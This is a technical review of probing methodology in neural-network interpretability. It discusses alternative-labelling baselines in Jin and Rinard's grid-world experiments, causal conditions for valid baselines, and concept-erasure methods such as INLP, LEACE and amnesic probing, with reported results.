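| turnLeft | (1, 0), north | (−1, 0), north | (0, 1), north |

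The model is not trained on the new meanings of the commands. If its representations hold only the starting grids and the commands, a new probe should learn the new meanings as well as the original probe learned the old ones, and the two should score about the same. If the representations hold the robot's actual state, the original probe only has to read that state, while the new probe has to convert it into a different one, so the new probe should score lower.

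Jin and Rinard require the new meanings to reassign what existing commands do, without adding new actions such as a diagonal jump of three squares. The new meanings must also preserve how commands combine, so that a program is still a list to execute from left to right. A probe could then apply the same kind of procedure to the record under either set of meanings.

### The scores

For the current state at the end of training, the results were as follows. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

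| Probe | Original | Flip | Gap | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 10.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 66.7 | 12.4 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 6.2 |

Every probe did best on the original meanings, so Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis. They also tracked the gaps through the second half of training, as the model learned to write correct programs. For the linear probe, the flip gap grew as the model improved, and the model's success rate accounts for 86.9% of the variation in the gap. One would expect this if the model was learning what the commands do.

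Their claims of statistical significance also come from regressing the gap on the model's success rate over about ten snapshots of a single training run. That sample is small, and its points are not independent. The adversarial gap for the largest probe fails even this test (p = 0.169), although at 6.2 points it is more than three times as large as the same probe's flip gap, which passes.

Early in training the original scores were erratic and sometimes high, because the model's programs were so repetitive that a probe had little to learn. About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every request with the same program of nine pickMarker commands. The flip gap was near zero during this early period, which Jin and Rinard cite as evidence that the method corrects for what the probe learns. The snapshot with identical programs doesn't support that claim, because the flip rule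 leaves pickMarker unchanged, so the flipped labels were identical to the original ones and no probe could have produced a gap. The adversarial gap was also noisy in this period and often negative, which Jin and Rinard attribute to some sets of programs being easier to trace under the adversarial meanings.

### Why the gap shrinks for stronger probes

The flip gap falls steadily from 5.9 points to 1.7 as the probe gets larger. A larger probe can predict the new labels better either by interpreting the commands itself, if the representation records them, or by translating the original state into the flipped one.

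Translation is particularly easy for the flip. We number the directions 0 for north, 1 for east, 2 for south and 3 for west, and count in a circle, so that 3 + 1 = 0. A robot that starts in direction d₀ and has turned right r times and left l times faces d = d₀ + r − l. Under the flip it faces d* = d₀ − r + l, which equals 2d₀ − d. The flip therefore exchanges east and west if the robot started facing north or south, and exchanges north and south if it started facing east or west. The other two directions stay the same. If no obstacle interferes, the robot's path under the flip is a mirror image of its original path.

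A probe that can decode the starting and current directions can therefore compute the flipped direction without using the program. Combining the two is difficult for a linear probe, but not for one with a hidden layer. The facing-an-obstacle feature is harder to translate because the mirrored robot stands on a different square, so the probe would also need information about the map.

The adversarial gap rises from 10.1 to 12.4 points with the first hidden layer, then falls to 6.2 with the second. The linear probe recovers relatively little of the original state, so its accuracy has little room to fall. Its adversarial score of 53.1 also shows no relation to the model's success rate over training, which suggests that the score is close to what a linear probe gets by guessing likely states. The first hidden layer adds 15.9 points on the original states and 13.6 on the adversarial ones. The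 second adds 3.2 and 9.4, so at that point the probe mostly uses the extra capacity to work out the new labels.

If the commands and the starting grid can be recovered from the representation, a strong enough probe with enough data should close both gaps. This extends Pimentel and colleagues' argument from one labelling to two. The largest probe nearly closes the gaps on past states. For the state two commands back, it scored 85.4 on the original meanings, 84.0 on the flip and 83.1 on the adversarial ones. Its 85.4 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the network still encodes that state.

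Jin and Rinard say that their method makes it safe to use larger probes, which would otherwise give too many false positives. The method does guard against false positives, but with a large probe it can miss a real encoding, because the probe may do equally well on the alternative labels. Researchers should report the gap for several probe sizes and should not treat it as a measure of how much information the network encodes.

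### An alternative that is too hard

The gap could also arise simply because the new rule is harder than the old one. A probe will do worse on a harder rule even if the representation encodes only the text.

The adversarial rule looks harder. In the original language two of the five commands turn the robot, and under the adversarial meanings four do. Suppose a probe has the robot's exact direction and must predict the direction after one more command, which is equally likely to be any of the five. Under the original meanings the best guess is that the direction stays the same, which is right 60% of the time. Under the adversarial meanings the robot turns right with probability 2/5, turns left with probability 2/5 and keeps its direction with probability 1/5, so no guess is right more than 40% of the time.

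One of Jin and Rinard's additional experiments comes close to this situation. They blanked out the final grids and made the model process the random reference programs instead of writing its own. The model then cannot determine the next command, but the probe has to predict the state that follows it. The largest probe scored 63.8 on the original meanings and 51.3 on the adversarial ones. If accuracy on direction fell from 60% to 40% and the other two accuracies stayed the same, a score of 63.8 would drop to about 55.7. On this rough estimate, two-thirds of the gap between the two scores could come from the rule and would appear with any network.

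The estimate does not carry over directly to the main experiment, where the model chooses the next command itself and its representation can reveal the choice. But a probe that interprets a record still has to count more turns under the adversarial meanings, and an error in the direction makes every later position wrong. The adversarial rule meets Jin and Rinard's two requirements, since it uses only existing actions and preserves the way commands combine, but it is still not a fair comparison.

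### A network trained in a different world

In a second paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), Jin and Rinard object that existing controls for the probe rarely come with formal guarantees, which makes them hard to apply correctly and to interpret. The objection also applies to their own first experiment, whose requirements were informal. They replace those requirements with a definition of what the researcher is trying to measure and conditions under which a label change measures it.

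The definition is based on causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the paths that produce it. For example, rain makes people carry umbrellas partly because they can see it and partly because the forecast predicted it. The indirect effect through the forecast is how much umbrella-carrying would drop on a rainy day if the forecast had been for sun.

Here the cause is the rule M that governs what the commands do, and the outcome is the probe's accuracy. M affects accuracy by three routes, through the network's training text, the probe's training labels, and the probe's test labels. Only the first route involves what the network learned. To isolate it, one would change the rule for the network's training text and keep the original rule for the probe's labels.

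So the counterfactual of interest is the representation that a network would have produced had it grown up in a world with a different rule M′. Write acc(A, B) for the expected accuracy when the network trains on text from world A and the probe trains and is tested under rule B. The indirect effect is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

If the network gives the probe only a record of the text, the world the network came from should not matter, and the effect should be zero. If the network learned something specific to M, the probe should perform worse with the network from the other world.

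Measuring acc(M′, M) directly means training a second network, which is impractical for a large model. A researcher who has only the original network can measure acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′), by training two probes. The difference between these is what the first experiment reported. Jin and Rinard call M′ a valid baseline for M if it meets two conditions:

1. acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M). A network and probe that both live in the alternative world do at least as well as a network and probe that both live in the real one.
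2. acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M). When network and probe come from different worlds, the probe does at least as well on the alternative rule as on the real one.

The first condition requires M′ to be no harder than M when the network's training matches the probe's labels, and the second requires the same when it does not.

Now suppose that the measured gap, acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), is greater than zero. By condition 2, replacing acc(M, M′) with acc(M′, M) subtracts the same amount or less, so

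acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) > 0.

The left-hand side is the indirect effect, which is therefore positive. Condition 1 gives the corresponding result for the other world:

acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) > 0.

A network trained under M′ would therefore have an advantage on M′, just as the real network has one on M. Each half of the proof uses one condition, so a researcher interested only in the real network needs only condition 2. The proof also shows that the measured gap is a lower bound on both effects.

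Some invented numbers show what can go wrong:

| | acc(M, M) | acc(M′, M′) | acc(M, M′) | acc(M′, M) | Measured gap | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid baseline | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Harder baseline | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 |

In the first row, 0.82 is at least 0.80 and 0.70 is at least 0.68, so both conditions hold. The gap of 0.10 correctly indicates an effect but slightly understates it.

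In the second row, probes score 0.80 on M and 0.65 on M′ whichever world the network was trained in. This would happen if every network stored a plain record of the text and M′ were harder to interpret than M. Both conditions fail, and the network has learned nothing about the rule, even though the measured gap is larger than in the valid case.

A researcher with one network sees only the 0.80 and the 0.65 in that row, or the 0.80 and the 0.70 in the row above, and cannot tell from either pair which baseline is valid.

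### Defending a baseline without training a second network

Each condition involves acc(M′, M′) or acc(M′, M), which the researcher has not measured. The proof removes the need to retrain only if the researcher has some other reason to believe the conditions hold.

Symmetry can supply an M′ that meets condition 1. Let M′ exchange the meanings of two commands that random programs use equally often. Swapping the two names throughout the training text from world M then gives text distributed exactly like the text that world M′ would have produced. A network that starts from random weights has no prior preference for either name, so on average acc(M′, M′) = acc(M, M).

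The same renaming turns a network from M with a probe on M′ into a network from M′ with a probe on M, because swapping the names twice restores the original rule. So acc(M, M′) = acc(M′, M), and condition 2 holds too. The measured gap equals the indirect effect for such a swap.

The second step fails if M′ rotates three meanings, so that "move" turns right, "turnRight" turns left and "turnLeft" moves. Renaming still turns M into M′, so condition 1 holds. But it turns M′ into a third rule, M″, because rotating twice does not restore the original meanings. This shows only that acc(M, M′) = acc(M′, M″), so condition 2 needs a separate argument. Swaps are safer because the claim about the real network depends on condition 2.

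The adversarial rule from the first experiment assigns "turn right" to two commands and "turn left" to two others, and it drops both marker actions. It is therefore not a rearrangement of the five meanings, and no renaming of commands can produce it.

An experiment that did train a network in each world shows how much a change of rule can matter. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) generated text from an artificial language of logical formulas built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not". In one version, an expression always has the same truth value. In the other, the grammar is the same, but the text around an expression can reverse its value. They trained a language model of about 87 million parameters on each version and then trained a probe to judge whether two new formulas were equivalent.

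With the simpler of the two ways of representing a formula, the probe reached 98.8% on the first language and 79.9% on the second. If the first language is M and the second is M′, these figures are acc(M, M) and acc(M′, M′), and condition 1 fails by almost nineteen points. A researcher who had trained only the first network and used the second language as a baseline could have mistaken some of the second language's greater difficulty for evidence of encoding. If the languages were swapped, condition 1 would hold.

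For small networks, the best defence is to train the second network, as Wu and colleagues did. Jin and Rinard's first model took around eight days to train on a single graphics processor, so training a counterpart under M′ is practical and would make all four accuracies measurable. The proof is most useful for large models, where retraining is infeasible, but symmetry is least plausible for those models. In ordinary text, plus and minus signs differ in frequency and in what surrounds them, so swapping them would not produce text from an otherwise identical world.

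### How the correction can reverse a ranking

The second paper also divides the hidden states into those the training text determines and those it leaves open. Suppose the text contained only one program, in which the robot puts down a marker and then turns right. The ordinary meanings of the two commands would explain the final grid. It could also be explained if the first command sent the robot to a random square and the second brought it back, put down the marker and turned the robot right. The two explanations agree on everything in the text but disagree about the state between the two commands.

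Jin and Rinard call a hidden state free if rules that fit the training text equally well can disagree about it, and bound otherwise. A researcher can train the probe on one kind and test it on the other. If a probe trained on bound states could predict free ones, that would suggest that the network's representations extend what it learned to cases that the text did not determine.

Jin and Rinard report evidence of this for new sequences of actions.

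Subtracting a baseline can change which score looks more impressive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe scores 50% on free states and 56% on bound ones, and that a new probe trained under an alternative rule scores 37% and 50%. The first probe's score is higher on bound states, but subtracting the second probe's scores as a baseline leaves 13 points for free states and only 6 for bound ones. The larger difference for free states is meaningful only if the baseline is valid for both kinds of state. If the alternative rule were unusually hard to apply to free states, the same reversal could appear with a network that had learned nothing about the original rule.

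### Left and right

Exchanging left and right produced a small gap in the main grid-world experiment, between 1.7 and 5.9 points for the current state, and the gap grew significantly as the model improved. In the experiment with blank final grids, it almost vanished, falling from 5.9 points to 0.4 for the linear probe, from 2.3 to 0.1 with one hidden layer, and from 1.7 to 0.2 with two.

The final grids may explain the difference. In the main experiment, the model's input includes five final grids produced by running a program under the original meanings, and these stay the same when the labels change. A final grid is a strong hint about where the robot was shortly before the end. A probe can use this hint directly under the original meanings but has to reflect it first under the flip. Part of the gap could therefore come from the input, even if the model had learned nothing about turning.

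The experiment with blanked grids also required the model to process programs it had not written, in a format that did not appear in its training. Still, the gap is clearly not a stable feature of the network.

Jin and Rinard say that, in the formal version, a researcher must know what the text itself would have been under the other rule. The first experiment did not meet this requirement. If the final grids also come from M′, the original labels lose their special connection to the text, and one would expect a gap near zero. Anyone who changes a labelling rule should check whether the input contains other consequences of the old rule, and either regenerate or hide them.

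### What a gap of zero means

A network can encode direction and still produce a null result for left and right. If it perfectly encodes the robot's starting direction d₀ and current direction d at every step, a capable probe can also compute the flipped direction, 2d₀ − d, and so predict the labels under either rule. The same is true of a network from the mirrored world, so the indirect effect is zero.

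The toy example of ab, where a and b are each +1 or −1, illustrates the same point. If the alternative rule were −ab, even a linear probe could switch rules by reversing one weight, so the baseline would be valid but useless. A good alternative rule has to be as easy as the original to compute from the text but hard to obtain from the original answer. These conditions conflict in the grid world, where the flip meets only the first and the adversarial rule meets only the second. Swapping "move" and "turnRight" would be a better candidate than either, since the symmetry argument covers it and the new path is not a reflection of the old one.

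A probe can also miss information that the network stores in a form or place the probe does not reach. *Excess Separability*, a 2026 paper on detecting whether a model trained on its own test questions, states the accepted view that a negative result shows only that a linear probe cannot decode the property at the chosen point. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), for example, used linear probes to try to read the value of every variable from a single representation in a network that had learned to follow chains of variable assignments. At the best layer, the probes got 30.87% of the assigned values right and recovered the complete set only 8.90% of the time.

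Copying activations from one run of that network into another still showed how specific values travelled through it to the answer. The network apparently fetched each value when it was needed and never built a full table. Changing the rule would not have helped the probes, because their low score under the real rule left little room for a lower score under a different one.

### Properties with only one labelling

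The method needs a second rule that could have generated the data. Such a rule is easy to imagine for commands, arithmetic operators or the moves of a game, but Jin and Rinard concede that there may not be one for a property such as part of speech.

To apply the method to nouns and verbs, a researcher would have to change a word's part of speech while keeping its usage fixed, which is impossible because part of speech describes how a word is used. If people used "dog" as they now use "run", the text would change wherever the word occurs, and the network would be reading different sentences. If the text stayed the same, "dog" would still behave as a noun and the new label would be wrong. By contrast, a researcher can change what a command does to a robot without changing where the command appears in programs.

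For properties like part of speech, the researcher has to change the input or the representation rather than the labeling rule. Renaming the tags, so that every noun becomes a "verb" and every verb a "noun", doesn't change the prediction problem, so any probe will score the same as before. Giving each word an arbitrary tag only recreates the control task.

### Use since 2024

Few studies seem to have adopted valid baselines. Recent ones still mostly shuffle labels, even where an alternative rule would be easy to write. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) trained linear probes to predict properties of programs from the representations of AI agents that were editing them. It then retrained each probe on randomly permuted labels to confirm that the probes were decoding a signal already present in the representations. That check would miss a probe that infers a property of the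 program from a record of its text.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) preserves more structure. Its networks track a changing state through a sequence of symbols, and its control gives each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence. Each series is realistic but unrelated to the symbols it is paired with. Control accuracy stayed at the level obtainable from position alone. On parity (whether a running count is odd or even), it was between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997. This excludes position and memorisation as explanations, but leaves open whether a probe computes the state from the symbols. A linear probe cannot compute parity from a plain list of symbols, so on that task the probe's simplicity rules out this possibility without the need for an alternative rule.

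Besides random labels, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a comparison with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of test items. In the grid world, this would be a classifier trained on the starting grids and commands themselves. Its score would show how well a classifier can do by interpreting a perfect record of the input. This baseline needs no second rule, so there is no concern about whether that rule is harder. It would not be conclusive alone, because a network may store its record in a form that is easier or harder to interpret than the text.

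Researchers have also given reassigned meanings to the model instead of the probe. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven language models short programs together with formal rules for executing them. In one condition the rules exchanged familiar operators, so that a plus sign meant subtraction. The best models predicted a program's final state with up to 90% accuracy under the standard rules, but accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points with altered rules and more complex programs. These models thus relied heavily on the meanings they had learned in training. The study tested the models' behavior under new rules and did not locate the old meanings in any representation.

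*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) also avoids probe accuracy and instead tests whether a model learns new tasks as if it relied on a particular account of how the world works. This test can be used where no alternative labelling exists, but it evaluates the model's learning as a whole. A researcher still has to study a representation directly to find out whether it holds a particular property in readable form.

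## Removing the property and refitting the probe

When a property has no plausible alternative labelling, a researcher can instead remove it from the representation and see what a probe can still learn. The test has four steps:

1. Train a probe on the original representations and record its accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Use the training examples to fit a function that removes the property, and apply that function to every representation, including the held-out ones.
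3. Train a new probe from scratch on the stripped representations and record its held-out accuracy.
4. Repeat the removal and the training with a random subspace that has as many dimensions as the one removed.

After the deletion, only a new probe can show whether the property is still there. Deleting a random subspace of the same size shows how much accuracy a probe would lose from any such deletion.

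### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed the removal method that much later work uses or tries to improve on, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It begins with a trained linear probe with weight matrix W. The nullspace of W is the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0, so the probe's weights respond to nothing in it. INLP projects every representation onto this nullspace. For a yes-or-no property with a single weight vector w, the projection is

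Px = x − (w·x / w·w) w,

which subtracts the part of x that lies along w. The old probe now gives every input the same score. A new probe can often still find the property, so INLP trains one on the projected data, deletes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. Each round deletes one direction for a two-valued property and up to k directions for a property with k values.

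A small example shows why one round is not enough. Suppose that singular and plural nouns are equally common and that a representation has two coordinates. The average plural noun is 2 units higher than the average singular noun on both. Within each group, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 on the first and 4 on the second. The best linear probe gives the first coordinate four times the weight of the second, because the first is less noisy, and it is right about 87% of the time. After INLP deletes the direction (4, 1), the group averages still differ along the remaining direction, and a new probe is right about 65% of the time. INLP then deletes that direction too, which leaves nothing of the representation. Deleting (1, 1), the direction in which the averages differ, would have removed the whole difference between them in one step.

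Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, which give each word one fixed representation. They used the 7,500 most male-associated words, the 7,500 most female-associated and 7,500 neutral ones, and ran 35 rounds of INLP. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating the two genders fell from 100% to 49.3%. They had chosen the gendered words by their position along the single direction from "she" to "he", yet concluded that dozens to hundreds of directions carried gender information. After the removal, a probe with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

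### Removing the difference in averages

RLACE, the method of *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), looks for the whole subspace at once by setting a probe and a projection against each other. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the game as

min over θ, max over P of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ),

where θ holds the probe's weights, yₙ is the label of example xₙ, ℓ is the loss, and P is a projection that deletes k directions. The algorithm alternates between steps that change θ to lower the loss and steps that change P to raise it. Averaging two projections does not usually give another projection, which makes the search awkward. RLACE therefore also allows matrices that only shrink some directions, and converts the result into a true projection at the end.

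*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) classes INLP and RLACE as predictive methods, because both depend on how well a probe can predict the property. LEACE, the method of *LEACE* (2023), needs no trained probe. It relies on a theorem that if the average representation is the same for every value of the property, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. The proof is short:

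1. A linear probe computes b + Wx. Averaged over all inputs with label i, its output is b plus W times the average representation for that label.
2. If those averages coincide, the probe's average output is the same for every label. Call it c.
3. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the probe's output. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over the inputs with a given label is therefore at least the loss at the average output, c.
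4. So the probe does no better than one that outputs c for every input.

The converse also holds for cross-entropy. If the averages differ, some linear probe beats every constant guess.

The averages coincide exactly when the representation has zero covariance with the labels. Many functions achieve this, including one that maps everything to zero. LEACE chooses the linear map (plus a constant) that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. Let μ be the average representation, Σ the covariance matrix of the representations, Σ⁺ its inverse (or pseudoinverse, if it has none), and S the whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let Q be the projection onto the directions that covary with the labels after whitening. Then

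r(x) = x − S⁺QS(x − μ).

For a two-valued property whose group averages differ by δ, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁺(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁺δ] δ.

The fraction measures how far x lies along the direction that best separates the groups, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of δ. The fraction differs by exactly 1 between the two group averages, so the subtraction makes the averages equal. LEACE removes only one direction here, which agrees with the bound that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives for binary properties. For a property with k labels, it removes at most k − 1 directions.

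A simpler method, mean projection, deletes the component of x along δ. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single mean projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less. In the two-coordinate example, centred on its average, mean projection moves representations by a mean squared distance of 4.5 and LEACE by 3.6. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a single steering direction is equivalent to LEACE when the representation has zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, a condition that real representations rarely meet.

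The theorem covers convex losses such as cross-entropy but not accuracy, which matters when interpreting a refitted probe's score. For example, if every singular noun is at 0 along some direction, while two-thirds of plural nouns are at −1 and the rest at +2, both groups average 0 and a logistic regression learns nothing from this direction. Yet a rule that labels everything below −0.5 as plural is right 83% of the time if the groups are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUROC.

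Removing a property can also succeed over a whole dataset but fail within parts of it. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a probe may be unable to decode gender across all professions together but able to decode it among nurses alone. Researchers making a claim about a particular kind of input should therefore refit the probe on that kind of input.

### What the refitted probe can show

After a successful linear removal, a refitted linear probe is guaranteed to fail, so its failure confirms only that the removal worked. The number of directions removed is more informative. If deleting a few directions brings the probe to chance and deleting the same number of random ones does not, the linear encoding was concentrated in those few directions.

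There are two possible explanations when a multi-layer probe still succeeds, like the one that recovered gender from the GloVe vectors. The probe may be recomputing the property, as the one in the toy example does when it derives ab from a and b after the third coordinate is gone. Or the network may encode the property nonlinearly. For example, it might put singular nouns near zero on some coordinate and plural nouns far from zero on either side. The group averages would be equal, so a linear method would find nothing to remove, but a multi-layer probe could read the property from the absolute value.

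A second removal can sometimes show whether the probe combines a and b or uses a separate nonlinear copy of their product. If it combines them, removing a as well should reduce its accuracy to chance, because in the toy example no probe can predict the product from b alone. A separate copy would survive the second removal. This test works only if the researcher has correctly guessed which features the probe combines, and a probe may be able to combine other features instead.

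### Removing what nonlinear probes can read

The obvious remedy is to prevent nonlinear probes from recovering the property too. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* extends the minimax game to probes that use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The kernel implicitly maps the representations into a larger space, where the probe is linear. The removal worked against the kernel it was fitted to, but *LEACE* and *Refit the Probe* both report that it did not transfer well to other kernels.

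*Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of a neural probe instead. Let f(x) be the probe's log-odds for the property, which is zero when the probe considers both values equally likely. The method replaces x with

x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²,

which would make f exactly zero if the probe were linear near x. Since it isn't, the method retrains the probe and repeats. Each representation moves in its own direction, so the procedure does not steadily reduce the number of dimensions as INLP does.

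If a property is determined by other properties, hiding it from every nonlinear probe also destroys information about those other properties. For example, making the product ab unreadable requires destroying information about a or b, because a probe could otherwise compute ab from them. *LEACE* conjectures that protecting a representation against nonlinear probes in general, without damaging it, is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a representation could hold the property in encrypted form, which no practical probe could read and no practical method could find and remove.

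### Feeding the stripped representation back

The refitted probe shows how much of the property can still be decoded. To test whether the network uses the property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed it from BERT's final representations with INLP, passed the edited representations to the word-prediction layer, and measured the change in accuracy (*Amnesic Probing*).

As a first control, they deleted the same number of random directions. As a second, they attached the correct label to each stripped representation, as a trainable code of 32 numbers, and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. These are their results for sentences in which BERT can see the word it has to predict. Word accuracy before any removal was 94.12% for the first three properties and 94.00% for the others.

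| Property removed | Directions | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After adding labels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.00 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.50 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.34 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.53 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
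| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.12 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.09 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

A probe could read phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, yet removing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal (p = 0.871). Elazar and colleagues conclude that a property can be encoded without being used. The phrase boundary result supports this well. The lack of correlation adds little support, since a test on six properties can detect only a very strong relationship, and the removals differed greatly in size.

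The result for grammatical relations is also weak. BERT's representations have 768 dimensions, so deleting 738 of them leaves only 30, and random deletion did nearly as much damage. When the word to be predicted was masked, accuracy was 4.67% after both kinds of deletion.

The label control also needs careful interpretation. With 12 tags, accuracy rose to 97.26%, higher than before the removal, because the retrained output layer received correct labels that BERT never receives. Elazar and colleagues found that the same treatment improved intact representations by 3 to 4 points. The recovery in accuracy shows that the label can repair the damage, but the repaired network may use the label differently from the original.

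### Smaller removals, smaller effects

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties with gentler methods. Each cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, followed by accuracy after deleting as many random directions:

| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech (45 tags) | Part of speech (12 tags) |
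|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 / 4.67 | 14.60 / 4.86 | 72.95 / 90.21 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 / 93.98 | 65.39 / 93.85 | 86.87 / 94.05 |
| LEACE | 86.82 / 93.71 | 70.96 / 94.01 | 90.18 / 93.95 |

In this replication, INLP needed more rounds than in the original study to remove the 45 tags, and for two of the three properties random deletion did more harm than the targeted removal. Removing the 45 tags with LEACE lowered word accuracy by 23 points, compared with almost 80 for INLP, so most of INLP's apparent effect came from deleting other information. After the labels were added back, accuracy was about 97% for all three properties with the gentler methods and 87% to 97% with INLP.

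Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run but say that others gave similar results. The random control is also easier to pass when the removal is small. Deleting 45 random directions out of 768 hardly affects BERT, and the directions that separate word classes probably carry more of the variation between representations than random ones do. *Refit the Probe* includes a stricter control that compares a probe's direction with random directions of about the same variance. Deleting those random directions reduced task accuracy by at most 0.4%, so in that study high variance alone did not explain the damage.

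The choice of removal method can also change where a property appears to matter. *LEACE* reports an experiment that removed 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, one layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions but left the tags decodable above chance, and the effect on word prediction was largest at layer 6. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, and the effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11.

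After a linear removal at one layer, later layers can rebuild the property from what remains because they are nonlinear. Concept scrubbing, also introduced in *LEACE*, therefore removes the property from the input to every layer. It works from the first layer to the last, fitting each removal to representations that the earlier removals have changed. On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random subspaces left the loss at 0.69. An older method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24.

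Even LEACE seems to do damage when applied to every layer. On Pythia 12B, another language model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. Predicting each token from its overall frequency alone would give a loss of 2.66, without any information about the next word's part of speech. Losing that information can't explain why the scrubbed model does even worse, so the repeated edits probably disrupted other processing as well.

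### When the network stores several copies

Many researchers use a simpler version of the test that deletes only the probe's direction. Barez and colleagues define amnesic probing for a two-valued property this way but warn that redundant representations can hide the effect. *Refit the Probe* checked whether the deletion removes the property at all.

The main experiments used five types of four-layer network: a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Each representation had 128 numbers. The networks learned three tasks, with four training runs for each combination of task and architecture. In parity, the network tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In S3, each symbol rearranges three objects in one of two ways, and the network tracks which of the six possible orders they are in. In Dyck, it tracks how deeply a sequence of brackets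 is nested.

Deleting the probe's direction did not remove the property. For the transformer on Dyck, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. For Mamba on Parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. Refitted probes also recovered accuracy after the deletion of every direction the original probe used to distinguish the labels. Removing a single direction changed refitted accuracy by more than 0.02 in only two of the 60 networks.

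An example in the paper explains the result: a network stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate gives (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second coordinate with no loss. The output collapses if the later layers read the first coordinate and stays the same if they read the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network could do the task without y, because the representation still contains y.

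On Dyck, deleting one direction reduced the transformer's task accuracy by close to a third, although the refitted probe lost no accuracy. On Parity and S3, a single deletion reduced task accuracy by at most 4.9%, which a researcher might have taken as evidence that the networks did not use the property. An appendix lists larger losses on Parity, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the details of the test.

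The paper then used INLP to delete directions until no linear probe beat chance, up to a limit of 100, and ran the networks on the stripped representations. On Parity and S3, this cost between 78% and 98% of task accuracy (measured above chance) in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Random subspaces of the same size cost at most 3.9%. The table gives some of the averages:

| Task and network | Directions removed | Refitted probe (chance) | Task loss | Loss with random subspace |
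|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 (0.500) | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 (0.500) | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 (0.500) | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| S3, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 (0.167) | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| S3, transformer | 96 | 0.194 (0.167) | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 93.2% | 58.6% |

These results show convincingly that the small effects of single deletions were misleading, but they are weaker evidence that the networks need the property. On Parity, the LSTM lost nearly all its task accuracy while a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. By the paper's own standard, that loss can't show that the LSTM needs parity, because the removal had not made parity unavailable. In seven of the ten combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 directions before the probe fell to chance.

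The large losses on Parity and S3 are also unsurprising. In most of these networks, the removal took place at the last layer, and the property was the answer the network had to output. Little but the output layer comes after that. If no linear probe can recover the answer there, an ordinary linear output layer will usually fail too.

One run of Mamba on Parity was an exception. Deleting 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514, but the network still solved the task with no loss. The network may have decoded parity nonlinearly, or with a linear rule that ordinary probe training misses, as in the example with equal averages. The paper does not explain the result. Even complete linear removal may therefore leave a network all the information it needs.

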